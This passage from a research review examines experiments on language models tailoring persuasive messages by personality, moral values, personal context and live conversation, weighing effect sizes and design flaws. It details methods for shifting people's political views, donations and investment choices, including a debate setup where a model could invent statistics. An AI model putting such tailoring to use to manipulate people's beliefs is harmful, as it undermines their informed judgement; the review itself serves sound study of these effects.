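Keeping the content fixed isolates the effect of style, but it also prevents the model from choosing different arguments for different people, which may be the most useful kind of tailoring in politics. The customised messages in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* may also have lacked this benefit, since they varied the wording more than the arguments.

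### When everyone prefers the same version

Xu and colleagues also found that some topics seem to suit messages written for one end of a personality trait. In their third experiment, they chose four topics that psychologists associated with one end of a trait and a fifth, bottled water, that they considered neutral. They again fixed the main content of the messages. Matching effects were significant in 16 of 18 tests and ranged from 0.27 to 0.68 standard deviations. But for every topic except water, participants as a whole also preferred the version that matched the end of the trait associated with the topic.

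| Topic | Version that people preferred overall | Strength of preference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Music festival | High extraversion | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| Disaster relief donations | High agreeableness | 0.49 to 0.52 |
| Photography workshop | High openness | 0.31 to 0.35 |
| Collectible toys in sealed "blind boxes" | Low conscientiousness | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| Bottled water | No clear preference | below 0.20 |

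These preferences matter more for a persuader than the matching effects do. For the music festival, suppose the more and less extraverted halves of participants differed by 0.68 standard deviations, the largest matching effect in the experiment. Each half would then be 0.34 from the overall average. Since that average was at least 0.65 in favour of the extraverted message, the less extraverted half would still prefer it by about 0.3. An organiser who sent them the quieter message to match their personality would be sending the one they liked less.

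By the same calculation, the less agreeable half slightly preferred the warm, agreeable message about disaster donations. In the second experiment, even the less conscientious half preferred the dutiful vaccination message. The matching effect is real in these cases, but most people should get the same message. Very introverted people might still prefer the quieter festival message, since the calculation covers only the average for each half.

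Tailoring can help more for a product like bottled water, where no version is the general favourite. Xu and colleagues therefore advise persuaders to start with the style that fits the topic and rely on personality mainly when the topic has no strong image. Some of these images may be specific to China, and the researchers chose the topics by expert judgement without first surveying ordinary people about them.

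The slopes in the iPhone and sneaker experiments show that extraverts leaned further than introverts towards the extraverted advertisement. Again, they do not show whether introverts preferred the introverted one, which an advertiser would also need to know.

### AI-written and human-written advertisements

Tailoring by a language model could also be worthwhile just because it is cheap, if the model writes about as well as a person. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using one-line advertisements for an invented phone. GPT-3.5 wrote one for people high in openness and one for people high in neuroticism, and the researchers took two human-written equivalents from an earlier study. Each of 400 Americans rated one advertisement and then chose a favourite from all four.

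The AI-written advertisements received 51.1% of the choices and the human-written ones 48.9%, which suggests that GPT-3.5 wrote about as well as the human authors. But the figure counts everyone's choices whatever their personality, so by itself it is weak evidence of how well either had tailored the message. The trait made more difference than the writer. The two openness advertisements together received 58% of the choices and the two neuroticism ones 42%.

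The ratings appear to give better evidence that tailoring has an effect. People high in openness rated their liking of the AI-written openness advertisement at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for other people, and were also more interested in buying the phone. People high in neuroticism gave the neuroticism advertisement lower ratings than other people did, but the differences were not significant. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that anxious people may become defensive when an advertisement touches on their worries.

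However, this analysis only compares how different people reacted to the same advertisement. People high in openness may just be keener on new phones, much as extraverts in the iPhone experiment were willing to pay more whichever advertisement they saw. To rule this out, the researchers would have to show that the greater enthusiasm of people high in openness was specific to the openness advertisement.

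A second experiment tested complete advertisements based on general persuasion principles rather than personality. The researchers made them with newer models, including GPT-5, and an image generator. When 800 people chose between these and human-made advertisements, they preferred the AI-made one 59.1% of the time. The preference was strongest for appeals to authority (63.0%) and popularity (62.5%), weaker for appeals to reason (59.5%), and negligible for claims of scarcity (51.5%).

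The two experiments differed in their models, pictures, participants and human competitors, and Meguellati and colleagues acknowledge that the effect sizes can't be directly compared. The results therefore don't establish that general principles work better than personality tailoring. They do suggest that better models also improve the generic advertisement that a tailored one has to beat.

### From ratings to views and behaviour

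Nearly every positive result in these experiments is a judgement about an advertisement. The main exception is the price questions, which had mixed results. In the Chinese experiments, people answered the questions about attitude and action by comparing the same two messages, so these questions did not separately measure change either. The effects on the three vaccination questions were almost identical, so people may have been reporting one overall preference three times.

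The political experiments did not measure people's opinion of a party or policy before and after reading, or compare readers with a control group. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* cites a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions, but this does not show which message changes more minds. Wei and colleagues describe related work in which giving a chatbot a personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

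Even if attitudes moved as much as ratings, the effect would be hard to detect. Ratings in the studies by Carrella and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 1.26 points, so the 0.06-point difference for ChatGPT's political advertisements is about 0.05 standard deviations. By the formula given earlier, an experiment that measured attitudes once would need nearly 7,000 people per group to detect a difference that small. The best evidence on behaviour still comes from the Facebook campaigns of 2017, which used human-written advertisements and did not assign viewers at random.

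One small study came closer to testing whether psychological data add anything to other personal data. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026) asked 90 people to describe five moments from the past week, including their mood, activity, motivation and surroundings. A version of GPT-4o used these details to write messages encouraging exercise, sometimes also using the person's Big Five scores. Even the messages written without the scores were therefore quite personal.

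People rated individual exercise reminders about equally whether or not the model had their personality scores. This held for every measure, including relevance, appropriateness and expected effectiveness. The reminders were hypothetical, so the ratings do not show whether anyone would have exercised more. But the result suggests that a personality profile may be less useful when the model already knows about the person's situation.

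Hofer and colleagues did find that people who happened to receive a larger share of personality-based messages gave better overall ratings on most measures. The researchers suggest that the benefit of a consistent, familiar style builds up over time. This is much weaker evidence than the comparison of individual messages, because the shares were not assigned at random. They varied only between 40% and 57%, depending on which messages the model sent, and each person rated all their messages in one study instead of receiving them over several weeks. A proper test would randomly assign people to weeks of messages with or without personality data and record how much they exercised.

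## Arguments framed for a person's moral foundations

Salvi and colleagues also expected data on people's moral values to make GPT-4 more persuasive. Moral values seem better suited than personality traits to political arguments, because people often defend their political positions in moral terms. Moral reframing takes advantage of this by giving people a different moral reason to support the same policy.

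The usual argument for same-sex marriage appeals to fairness, on the grounds that all citizens deserve equal treatment. An argument from loyalty instead presents same-sex couples as proud, patriotic Americans who belong to the national community. Someone who cares more about loyalty than equality might dismiss the first argument but see from the second that the policy fits a value they already hold. For this to work, the persuader has to know what the person values and find a convincing link between that value and the policy.

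### The founding experiments

Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, suspected that American conservatives cared less about the environment partly because of how campaigners talked about it. They found that appeals to care were more common than appeals to any other foundation in 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces. They then randomly assigned 308 people to read one of three texts. One appealed to care by describing the destruction of nature and urging people to protect it, one appealed to purity by describing pollution and urging people to clean it up, and the third was a history of neckties.

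Two years later, in *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) tested the method on four other policies. In two of the experiments, they presented liberals with arguments for conservative policies. The table shows how much more the reframed argument increased support for the position than the comparison text did.

| Policy and audience | Reframed argument | Comparison text | Difference in scale points |
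|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection, conservatives | Purity | Care | 0.60 |
| Environmental protection, conservatives | Purity | History of neckties | 0.39 |
| Obamacare, conservatives | Purity | Fairness | 0.38 |
| Military spending, liberals | Fairness | Loyalty and authority | 0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage, conservatives | Loyalty | Fairness | 0.58 |
| Same-sex marriage, conservatives | Loyalty | History of skiing | 0.52 |
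| English as official language, liberals | Fairness | History of neckties | 0.42 |

All these differences are statistically significant, and some are very large. The four later experiments used five-point scales, so the 0.58-point difference for same-sex marriage equals 14.5 percentage points, more than twice the effect of GPT-4's generic messages in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment. But the experiments were small, so the 95% confidence interval for the same-sex marriage result is wide, from 4.5 to 24.5 percentage points.

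The results also provide little evidence about committed conservatives. The figures for "conservatives" are estimates for people one standard deviation more conservative than the average participant, and most participants were liberal. In the environmental experiment, such a person would score about 4.4 on a scale where 4 is the midpoint and 7 is extremely conservative.

The same-sex marriage experiment is the most informative because it included both the usual fairness argument and an unrelated text on the history of skiing. The fairness argument had no significant effect on conservatives compared with the skiing text, so the loyalty argument's advantage came from persuading them, not from the fairness argument putting them off. Liberals supported same-sex marriage 0.44 points more after the fairness argument than after the loyalty argument. The best message therefore differed between the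 two groups, as it must for tailoring to work.

None of these experiments included a good argument without a moral frame, such as one about costs or practical benefits. They show that a matched moral argument can be more persuasive than a mismatched one or an irrelevant text, but not that it is more persuasive than the best generic message.

Only the experiment on official English measured people's moral foundations, while the others relied on political ideology. People who scored high on fairness supported the policy 0.48 points more after reading the fairness argument than after reading about neckties, while people who scored low showed no significant difference, which fits the theory. But the people who valued fairness most also supported the policy least to begin with, so their support had more room to rise. The experiment also didn't test a second argument, so we can't tell whether they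 would have responded just as well to a different one.

### Replications and failures

Early follow-ups were mostly encouraging. Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, describe several experiments in which messages based on loyalty, authority or purity narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives, including a Turkish replication of the purity result. One message increased conservatives' support for moving away from fossil fuels but had little effect on their intentions to act or their interest in learning more. In two other experiments, with 4,138 people, a presidential candidate with progressive economic policies won significantly more support with speeches that appealed to patriotism, family and tradition than with speeches that appealed to equality and social justice.

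Kim and colleagues then ran a stricter test with 705 American adults, having published their plan before collecting the data. They wrote separate environmental messages appealing to loyalty, authority and purity, and compared each with an ordinary environmental message. None of the three narrowed the political gap in people's intentions to conserve or their willingness to receive more information more than the ordinary message did.

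This does not necessarily contradict the 2013 result. Feinberg and Willer compared the purity message with a care message and a history of neckties, whereas Kim and colleagues tested whether reframing works better than a generic message on the same subject. Feinberg and Willer's messages also differed in strength. The purity message came with pictures of a smog-covered city, a person drinking contaminated water and a forest full of rubbish, while the care message showed tree stumps, a dead reef and cracked earth. Conservatives may have responded to the threat of dirty air and water more than to the moral language. Kim and colleagues used the same opening and closing sentences in their moral messages, so the messages differed less in substance.

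A second failure is harder to explain by the choice of comparison. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, a 2016 article by Wolsko and colleagues, compared matched messages with mismatched ones. It found a narrower political divide after appeals to patriotism and civic duty than after appeals to care and fairness. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) repeated that work in two new studies, and appeals to conservative values did not bridge the divide in attitudes or intentions in either one.

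Some of these failures might have come from inferring people's morals from their politics, but matching has also failed when researchers measured morals directly. In an experiment published in 2024, 715 American adults reported their moral foundations and read climate messages in one of five moral frames. Matching the frame to their foundations improved neither their ratings of the message nor their support for climate policy, while a mismatch lowered the ratings. This fits the finding by Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder that a mismatch can do more harm than a match does good.

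Meta-analyses do not resolve the disagreement. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues combined 702 experiments that matched messages to goals and needs as well as values, so their average does not estimate the effect of moral reframing alone. The University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* (2026) describes a meta-analysis that found appeals to moral obligation work especially well when combined with social norms and negative framing. But that meta-analysis covers moral appeals whether or not they fit the audience's values.

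### Automating moral arguments

Even if moral reframing works, people rarely do it without help. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write arguments for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and 84 conservatives to write arguments for official English that would persuade liberals. Only 9% of the liberals and 8% of the conservatives appealed to the other side's distinctive values, even though persuasive writers could win a $50 bonus. When other participants saw a standard argument and a reframed one together, most recognised that the reframed one would be more persuasive to the other side. A language model that reframed reliably would therefore give advocates arguments that most of them don't write themselves.

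*The Moral Debater* (Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues, 2022) describes a system, built shortly before ChatGPT appeared, that assembles arguments around chosen moral foundations. It extended Project Debater, IBM's automated debating system. A user chose a topic, a side and one or more foundations, and the system searched 400 million news articles for relevant sentences. A classifier labelled each sentence with the foundations it seemed to express, and the system kept only sentences labelled with chosen foundations and no others. It then grouped the remaining claims and evidence by theme and combined them into an argument.

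The classifier performed poorly on 220 arguments that people had labelled by hand. Only about a third of the foundations it assigned were correct, and it found a little over half of those the annotators had marked. Selecting sentences changed an argument's substance as well as its moral frame. When the system argued against globalisation, it cited lost traditions to appeal to loyalty, authority and purity, but gender inequality and harm to indigenous peoples to appeal to care and fairness.

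Three liberals and three conservatives ranked the arguments by effectiveness. Morally framed arguments seemed to do better when they challenged the reader's position, particularly among conservatives. Six readers are far too few to establish this, but the project showed that a computer could produce arguments based on specified moral foundations.

### Dividing 100 points among climate speeches

Matz and colleagues used ChatGPT to write the arguments, so they needed neither a search nor a classifier. In the experiment that also included sneaker advertisements, they asked it for five short political speeches in favour of climate action, each for people who score high on a different moral foundation. The 192 participants imagined five politicians giving the speeches and divided 100 points among the speeches according to how persuasive they found each one. They also filled in the 30-item Moral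 Foundations Questionnaire.

People with higher fairness scores gave more points to the fairness speech (standardised slope 0.25), and the same was true for authority (0.22) and loyalty (0.17). Matching had no significant effect for care or purity. The purity result is surprising, since purity was the foundation that had worked with conservatives in 2013.

The 100 points, like the two-ended scale for the iPhone advertisements, only compare messages with each other, so they cannot show whether a speech persuaded anyone. A person who gives each of the five speeches 20 points may have found them all excellent or all useless.

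As with the music festival messages, a matching effect does not show that people prefer the version written for them. People who value loyalty highly could give the loyalty speech more points than other people do, yet still give the most points to the fairness speech. The study also had no generic speech for comparison.

The speeches also differed in content. ChatGPT's fairness speech was about how climate change hits poor people and people of colour hardest, while its loyalty speech was about protecting the places and people one loves. A conservative could prefer the second for political reasons largely unrelated to how much they value loyalty. Political ideology, which Matz and colleagues measured with a single question, predicted how many points people gave to the care and fairness speeches together, with a slope of 0.22. That is about as strong as the matching effects for individual foundations,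 so the experiment offers little evidence that a persuader would learn more from a long moral questionnaire than from a person's politics.

Two later experiments in the series used the same speeches but matched them to people's ideology instead of their moral scores. In the first, 196 people rated the five speeches one at a time and said how much they would donate to each politician, from $1 to $100. More liberal people gave the care and fairness speeches higher ratings and donations relative to the other three. For each standard deviation increase in liberalism, this difference in donations grew by about $2.

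In the second, each of 320 people saw only the fairness speech or the loyalty speech. The matching effect on ratings was 0.23 standard deviations, but the effect on hypothetical donations was 0.08, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.30. As with the iPhone advertisements in the same experiment, matching clearly affected only what people thought of the message.

### Models told to reframe morally

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three much larger experiments on attitude change, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a language model for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

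For each conversation, the researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions on how to persuade. One was to use moral reframing, by aligning its position with the audience's core moral values. Another was simply to be as persuasive as it could, which left the method up to the model. Models given this basic instruction moved people's views by 8.3 percentage points compared with the control group, and models told to use moral reframing were significantly less persuasive. Moral reframing may still have changed people's views, because this comparison is with the basic instruction, not the control group.

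The models had no moral foundations questionnaire or any other measure of people's morals. In some conversations, they had personal data. In the first experiment, this was the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. In the other experiments, it could also include nine facts about the person, including age, party, ideology and how important they thought the issue was. In conversations without personal data, the models had only what people told them as they talked.

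The experiment therefore tested moral reframing as a strategy when the model had to infer each person's values. If it inferred them wrongly, the person received a mismatched argument, and earlier experiments suggest that such arguments do badly. A model with an accurate moral profile might do better with the same instruction. To test matching itself, researchers would have to tell every model to reframe, give only some of them people's real questionnaire scores, and compare the results.

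The basic instruction was also a strong baseline, because it left the model free to use moral arguments where they seemed promising and other arguments where they did not. The reframing instruction pushed the model towards moral arguments on every issue, including transport and mortgage rates, which have no obvious connection with loyalty or purity. Still, the result is useful to most campaigns, which have no data on voters' moral values. Telling a chatbot to appeal to those values is likely to make it less persuasive.

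### A chatbot with a moral profile

In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026), American adults filled in a moral foundations questionnaire and answered questions about transgender people in November 2024. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,430 of them to a conversation of about six exchanges with GPT-4o. They gave the model each person's questionnaire results and told it to argue for transgender rights in terms of that person's strongest values. For example, it might cite medical organisations to someone who valued authority, or mention families who stood by a transgender relative to someone who valued loyalty.

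The instructions also drew on deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen without judgement and invite people to reflect on their own experiences and values. The other 1,447 participants had no conversation and went straight to the final questions. The figures below are differences from this control group, adjusted for people's earlier answers and for who dropped out.

| Outcome | Straight afterwards | One week later |
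|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards transgender people, from 0 to 100 | 3.9 points (2.4 to 5.5) | 1.7 points (−0.7 to 4.7) |
| Agreement with statements supporting transgender rights | 0.09 SD (0.03 to 0.16) | 0.09 SD (−0.02 to 0.20) |
| Willingness to act, such as by signing a petition | 0.23 SD (0.15 to 0.31) | 0.04 SD (−0.08 to 0.17) |

*SD = standard deviations. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.*

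All three effects were significant straight after the conversation, but none was a week later. Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the effects faded. This fits warmth and willingness to act, but the estimate for agreement hardly changed. It lost significance because fewer than half of the participants returned for the second survey, which widened the interval. Conversations with a model can have longer-lasting effects. In the British experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month.

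Dropout could also have inflated the immediate results. Of those assigned to a conversation, 12.2% left before the final questions, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If those who left disliked the chatbot's arguments, those who stayed would look more supportive even if nobody had changed their mind. When the researchers made the worst assumptions about who left, only the effect on willingness to act stayed above zero. They consider this worst case extreme, and the effects remained under their other adjustments.

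The experiment cannot separate the effect of moral alignment from the effect of having a conversation, because it compared people who had a conversation meant to suit their values with people who had no conversation. The effect could come from the moral arguments, the friendly listening, the information about discrimination, or just spending several minutes on the subject. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge this and call for comparisons with generic conversations and with conversations built on the wrong values. An ordinary persuasive conversation is a serious rival explanation, because the basic instruction moved opinions by 8.3 points in the British experiments, though with different topics and questions.

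The researchers looked for indirect evidence in the transcripts. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score how much GPT-4o had emphasised each foundation, and compared the scores with people's questionnaire answers. GPT-4o emphasised fairness most in about nine conversations out of ten, whatever the person valued. It used both of a person's top two foundations in 36% of conversations, only one in 48% and neither in 16%.

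GPT-4o responded to the profiles, but unevenly. Raising a person's fairness score from the lowest possible to the highest increased the share of the model's moral emphasis placed on fairness by about 26 percentage points. The same change in the loyalty score increased the share placed on loyalty by only about 6 points. The researchers suggest that the model may have leaned towards fairness because of its safety training, the examples in the prompt or the topic itself, since arguments for equal rights are naturally about fairness.

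People whose top two values both featured in the conversation ended up about 4.8 points warmer towards transgender people than those for whom neither did, after adjusting for earlier warmth, ideology and several other characteristics. The two groups did not differ in how much their warmth changed further by the following week. The article's summary says the transcripts support the idea that moral matching "played a key role", but this analysis cannot show that much. Because GPT-4o argued from fairness with nearly everyone, the well-matched people were mostly those who already cared about fairness, and they may have been more open to any argument for transgender rights. The match also depended partly on what people said. Someone who was warming to the chatbot and began to talk about equal treatment could have prompted it to discuss fairness more. Crabtree and colleagues describe the evidence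 as suggestive and call for experiments that randomly assign the degree of matching.

### Missing facts or wrong guesses

One possible reason for the weak results is that moral language takes the place of facts. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, instructions that led models to make more factual claims also tended to make them more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim. If moral reframing removed two claims from a conversation, the expected loss would be about 0.6 points. But the eight instructions differed in many other ways, so something other than missing facts may have made reframing less persuasive. This explanation also fits the written messages less well. Kim and colleagues ended all their moral messages with the same practical advice about recycling, saving energy and driving less, so the moral language had not replaced that advice.

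The other possibility is that models guess people's values from stereotypes of their political group, a risk that Hackenburg and Margetts also raised. The experiment on official English gives an idea of how often such guesses would be wrong. The correlation between conservatism and how strongly people endorsed fairness, relative to the other foundations, was −0.53. If both follow a normal distribution, the chance of correctly guessing from someone's ideology whether they are above or below average on fairness is

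1/2 + arcsin(0.53) / π ≈ 0.68

When people ranked the five foundations instead, the correlation was only −0.24, which lowers the chance to 58%. In the made-up example of types X and Y, tailoring needed 67% accuracy to match the best generic message. The real threshold will vary, but guesses this inaccurate could easily cancel the benefit of moral reframing.

Wrong guesses about people's values plausibly explain the result in the British experiments, where the models had no moral data. But they cannot be the whole problem, because GPT-4o had people's actual questionnaire results in the transgender rights experiment and still argued mainly from fairness. A more accurate profile helps little if the model makes nearly the same argument to everyone. In the 2024 climate experiment, the researchers measured people's foundations and wrote messages for all five, so neither wrong guesses nor a model's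 habits can explain why matching brought no benefit. This suggests that knowing what someone values may not be enough to predict which argument will change their mind.

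## Chatbots that adapt to the person during a conversation

When a model writes a single message, it has to predict which argument will work on the reader, but in a conversation it can try one, see how the person answers and try another.

A chatbot can adapt to someone by changing what it argues, for example by talking about school places to a parent and pensions to someone near retirement. It can change how it speaks, for example by being livelier with an extravert. It can also just answer what the person has said. Researchers often call all three personalisation, although the last doesn't require a profile of the person.

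When a chatbot can adapt during a conversation, a profile of the person helps only if it contains something useful that the person has not said. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she opposes a wind farm near her village because of the noise. Without any other information about her, the chatbot can switch from arguing about jobs to explaining how loud the turbines would be from her village. Her age, party and personality might have suggested that she was worried about the view, but that guess has little value once she has named her objection.

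When researchers personalise every conversation, they cannot tell whether the profile made any difference. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three experiments in which Lin and colleagues had chatbots fit political arguments to people's stated preferences. When they analysed the results afterwards, personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. But a fourth experiment, which included a group without personalisation, found no significant difference. Other researchers have used conversations with a model to reduce belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, but they too personalised every persuasive conversation. The same uncertainty applies to the morally aligned conversations that Crabtree and colleagues compared with no conversation.

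### A conversation and a message about charity

In *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, White, Allen and colleagues (2025) asked 1,952 people to divide $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which has a reputation as one of the world's most effective charities. Before dividing the money, people had a personalised conversation with a model that argued for the foundation, read a static message written by a model, or had a control conversation. Compared with the control group, people gave the foundation 46.6% more after the personalised conversation and 28.7% more after the static message.

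These are relative increases. If the control group had given the foundation an average of 30 cents, for example, the message would have raised this to 38.6 cents and the conversation to 44 cents. The conversation therefore brought in about 14% more than the message. The message, which involved no exchange with the reader, produced more than 60% of the conversation's gain.

The rest of the gain need not come from personalisation. People in the conversation could ask questions and raise doubts, and they may also have read more evidence and spent longer thinking about the choice. The experiment covered only two of the four combinations that researchers would need to separate these influences:

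| | Not personalised | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Static message | +28.7% | Not tested |
| Conversation | Not tested | +46.6% |

Adding the missing conversation condition would show what personal information adds when people can already reply, but not how much of the gain comes from the model answering them. Researchers could test that by having people read a conversation the model had with somebody else. They would see a similar amount of evidence, but the model's replies would address another person's objections.

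*Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion* appears to report the same experiment, with 1,949 people and increases of 45.9% and 28.7%. Its summary attributes the result to compelling evidence and no longer describes the conversation as personalised. The design is compatible with either personalisation or compelling evidence as the explanation. Conversation was also more persuasive than static text in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so an advantage for conversation isn't by itself evidence that personal data helped.

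### Adding a profile to a debate

The small debate experiment by Timm and colleagues did vary whether the model had a profile of the participant. Each of the 33 participants took part in four debates with GPT-4o-mini and read two static arguments, all on different topics, for 198 interactions. Participants' opinions moved less when the model had their demographic and personality data (0.48 points, against 0.78 in the simple debate without them).

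Even the simple debate was already fairly specific to the person. The model had information on how strongly they agreed with the proposition, along with a short statement of their opinion in their own words. In each of three rounds, the person wrote at least 50 words and the model replied. The experiment therefore tested whether demographic and personality data make a model more persuasive when it already has a good deal of information about what someone thinks.

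With 33 people, the experiment was far too small to answer that. The published margins of error imply that people's changes of opinion had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If a person's changes on different topics are unrelated, an experiment of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 points or more, which is larger than the whole effect of the simple debate. The observed difference was a loss of 0.30 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 0.95 to a gain of about 0.35. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.30 points would take around 300 people.

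Another version of the debate moved people the most, by 1.15 points. In it, one copy of the model suggested how to appeal to the person, another supplied statistics (which it was free to invent), and a third wrote the reply. Timm and colleagues suggest that this planning helped the model concentrate on one or two of the person's traits instead of using them all. That is plausible, but no debate included the planning without the profile, so the planning alone could have caused the improvement. The difference between this version and the simple debate was also well within the margin of error.

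### Mirroring the user's personality

A chatbot can also use a personality profile to adjust how it talks without changing its arguments. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like others who resemble them, and some researchers expected this to apply to chatbots.

*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments, each with about 100 people. In the last one, people filled in a Big Five questionnaire and then chatted with two versions of GPT-4.1. One version took on the person's own scores and the other the opposite scores, so a talkative, trusting person would also meet a reserved, suspicious chatbot. People then rated statements such as "I felt that they understood me". They felt 0.57 standard deviations closer to the version that mirrored them, and 64% preferred it.

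People may have preferred the mirroring version for reasons other than similarity. It sent more positive messages and fewer negative ones, and people high in agreeableness or extraversion preferred it most strongly. For an agreeable person, the chatbot with the opposite personality would be disagreeable, and most people might dislike such a chatbot whatever their own personality. In the first experiment, people as a whole felt closer to a calm chatbot than to an anxious one, although anxious people felt closer to the anxious chatbot than other people did. A better test would compare the mirroring version with an ordinary chatbot or with one that had another participant's personality.

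The chatbot made friendly conversation and did not argue for anything, so these experiments provide no evidence about persuasion. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) measured both in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. In their study, 1,000 people in the UK discussed a topic, such as higher taxes for the rich, with a version of GPT-5 for up to five minutes. The researchers randomly made the model extraverted or introverted, and had it argue for or against the proposition.

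Neither the model's personality nor its similarity to the person's own made a detectable difference to persuasion. People moved towards the model's position by 0.198 points with the extraverted version and 0.200 with the introverted one. The researchers had planned for enough people to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, so a smaller benefit is still possible. In an older experiment they cite, dominant people preferred a dominant computer system and submissive people preferred a submissive one, but matching did not make the system more persuasive.

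Mirroring did not reliably make the chatbot more likeable either. Introverts trusted the introverted version less than extraverts did and were less satisfied with it. Eder and colleagues suggest that people who find it hard to keep a conversation going may want a partner who talks more.

Sharing the user's opinion had much clearer effects. People found a model that agreed with them more trustworthy and persuasive, but changed their views more after talking to one that disagreed. Part of this change may be a statistical artefact, because people whose first answer happened to be more extreme than their usual view tend to give a milder one the second time. That counts as movement towards a model that disagrees with them and away from one that agrees. The experiment had no control group without a conversation, which would have shown the size of this effect.

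### Personal style and personal reasons

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) independently varied a chatbot's manner of speaking and its use of personal circumstances. They asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with GPT-5.4 and then rank the companies again. GPT-5.4 defended a ranking that the researchers had assigned without regard to the person's own. It used the same evidence and followed the same six steps with everyone.

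The model adjusted its tone, punctuation, reply length and degree of caution to the Big Five scores of half the participants. For an independently chosen half, it connected every argument to their circumstances and values, for instance by discussing a company's risks in relation to their household income. Each column of the table gives the average for 120 people.

| Outcome | Flat style | Matched style | No personal context | Personal context |
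|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Movement towards the model's ranking (at most 4) | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Shift in likelihood of investing, towards the model's first choice over its last | 29.2 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 27.6 |
| Trust in the model's performance (0 to 7) | 5.32 | 5.33 | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Felt influenced by the model (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.46 | 5.20 |

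With personal context, the odds that people changed their rankings were 2.76 times as high (95% interval 1.62 to 4.68), and they ended up closer to the ranking the model was defending. The matched style had no significant effect once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

The evidence that context works better than style is weaker. The odds ratio was 1.72 for style and 2.76 for context, and based on the published intervals the difference is not significant (P of about 0.22). The direction of the changes supports context more strongly, because people who heard the matched style moved no closer to the model's ranking than people who heard the flat style.

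The effect on decisions was also limited. People invested no money, but rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company. Personal context had no effect on how far these ratings moved towards the model's first choice. It seems to have led people to reorder companies that they rated similarly, without making them much keener to invest in the one they ranked first.

Neither kind of adaptation changed people's trust in the model or their ratings of its intelligence, likeability or correctness. People who heard arguments about their own circumstances felt more influenced, but noticing the influence did not protect them from it. A company that monitored only users' trust in its chatbot would have missed the effect on their choices.

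Yazan and colleagues found almost the reverse. They asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city that planned to build a flood barrier. In the scenario, experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an assistant based on GPT-5.4 argued that they had exaggerated those risks. For some people, the assistant explained its arguments with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. For some, it wrote in a warm tone, with greetings, praise and emojis. The researchers measured how far people's confidence in the experts fell on a 100-point scale, and whether they still approved the budget.

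The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either personal analogies or warmth alone reduced its effect on people's confidence by about 7 points, while an assistant with both did about as well as the plain one. None of these changes detectably affected decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups either.

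The two experiments may disagree because the personal information was more relevant in one than in the other. Someone's income and age affect how much investment risk they should take, but their hobby has no bearing on a flood budget, so an analogy with gardening or football lengthens the answer without supporting it. The personalised answers were about 21 words longer, and the separate losses from analogies and warmth were no longer significant when the researchers controlled for length and readability. But length and readability changed along with the personalisation, so the analysis cannot establish that they caused the losses. The experiments also measured different outcomes, a ranking in one and both confidence in experts and a yes-or-no choice in the other.

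Both experiments used a single conversation, whereas *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had a summary of the person's answers to a long survey covering demographics, psychological scales, hobbies and life events. Another remembered previous conversations, and a third had no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, but no more so with the personalised versions. Personalisation also did not make them accept more of the impossible suggestions that the researchers included in a final task to test over-reliance.

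On the first day, people who used either personalised version were less willing to follow its advice, by 0.41 standard deviations for the survey version and 0.35 for the one with memory. The gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day. On the first day, the version with memory had nothing to remember and only the same instructions on how to personalise, so the instructions themselves may have made the advice less welcome. When an experiment compares a model given a profile and instructions to use it with a model given neither, researchers can mistake an effect of the instructions for an effect of the personal data.

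### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

The small November 2026 experiment by Wei and colleagues has the same problem. In half of the conversations, the chatbot, GPT-4 Turbo, received readings from sensors in a virtual-reality headset showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the latest turn. It also had instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone. In the other half, it had neither the readings nor the instructions.

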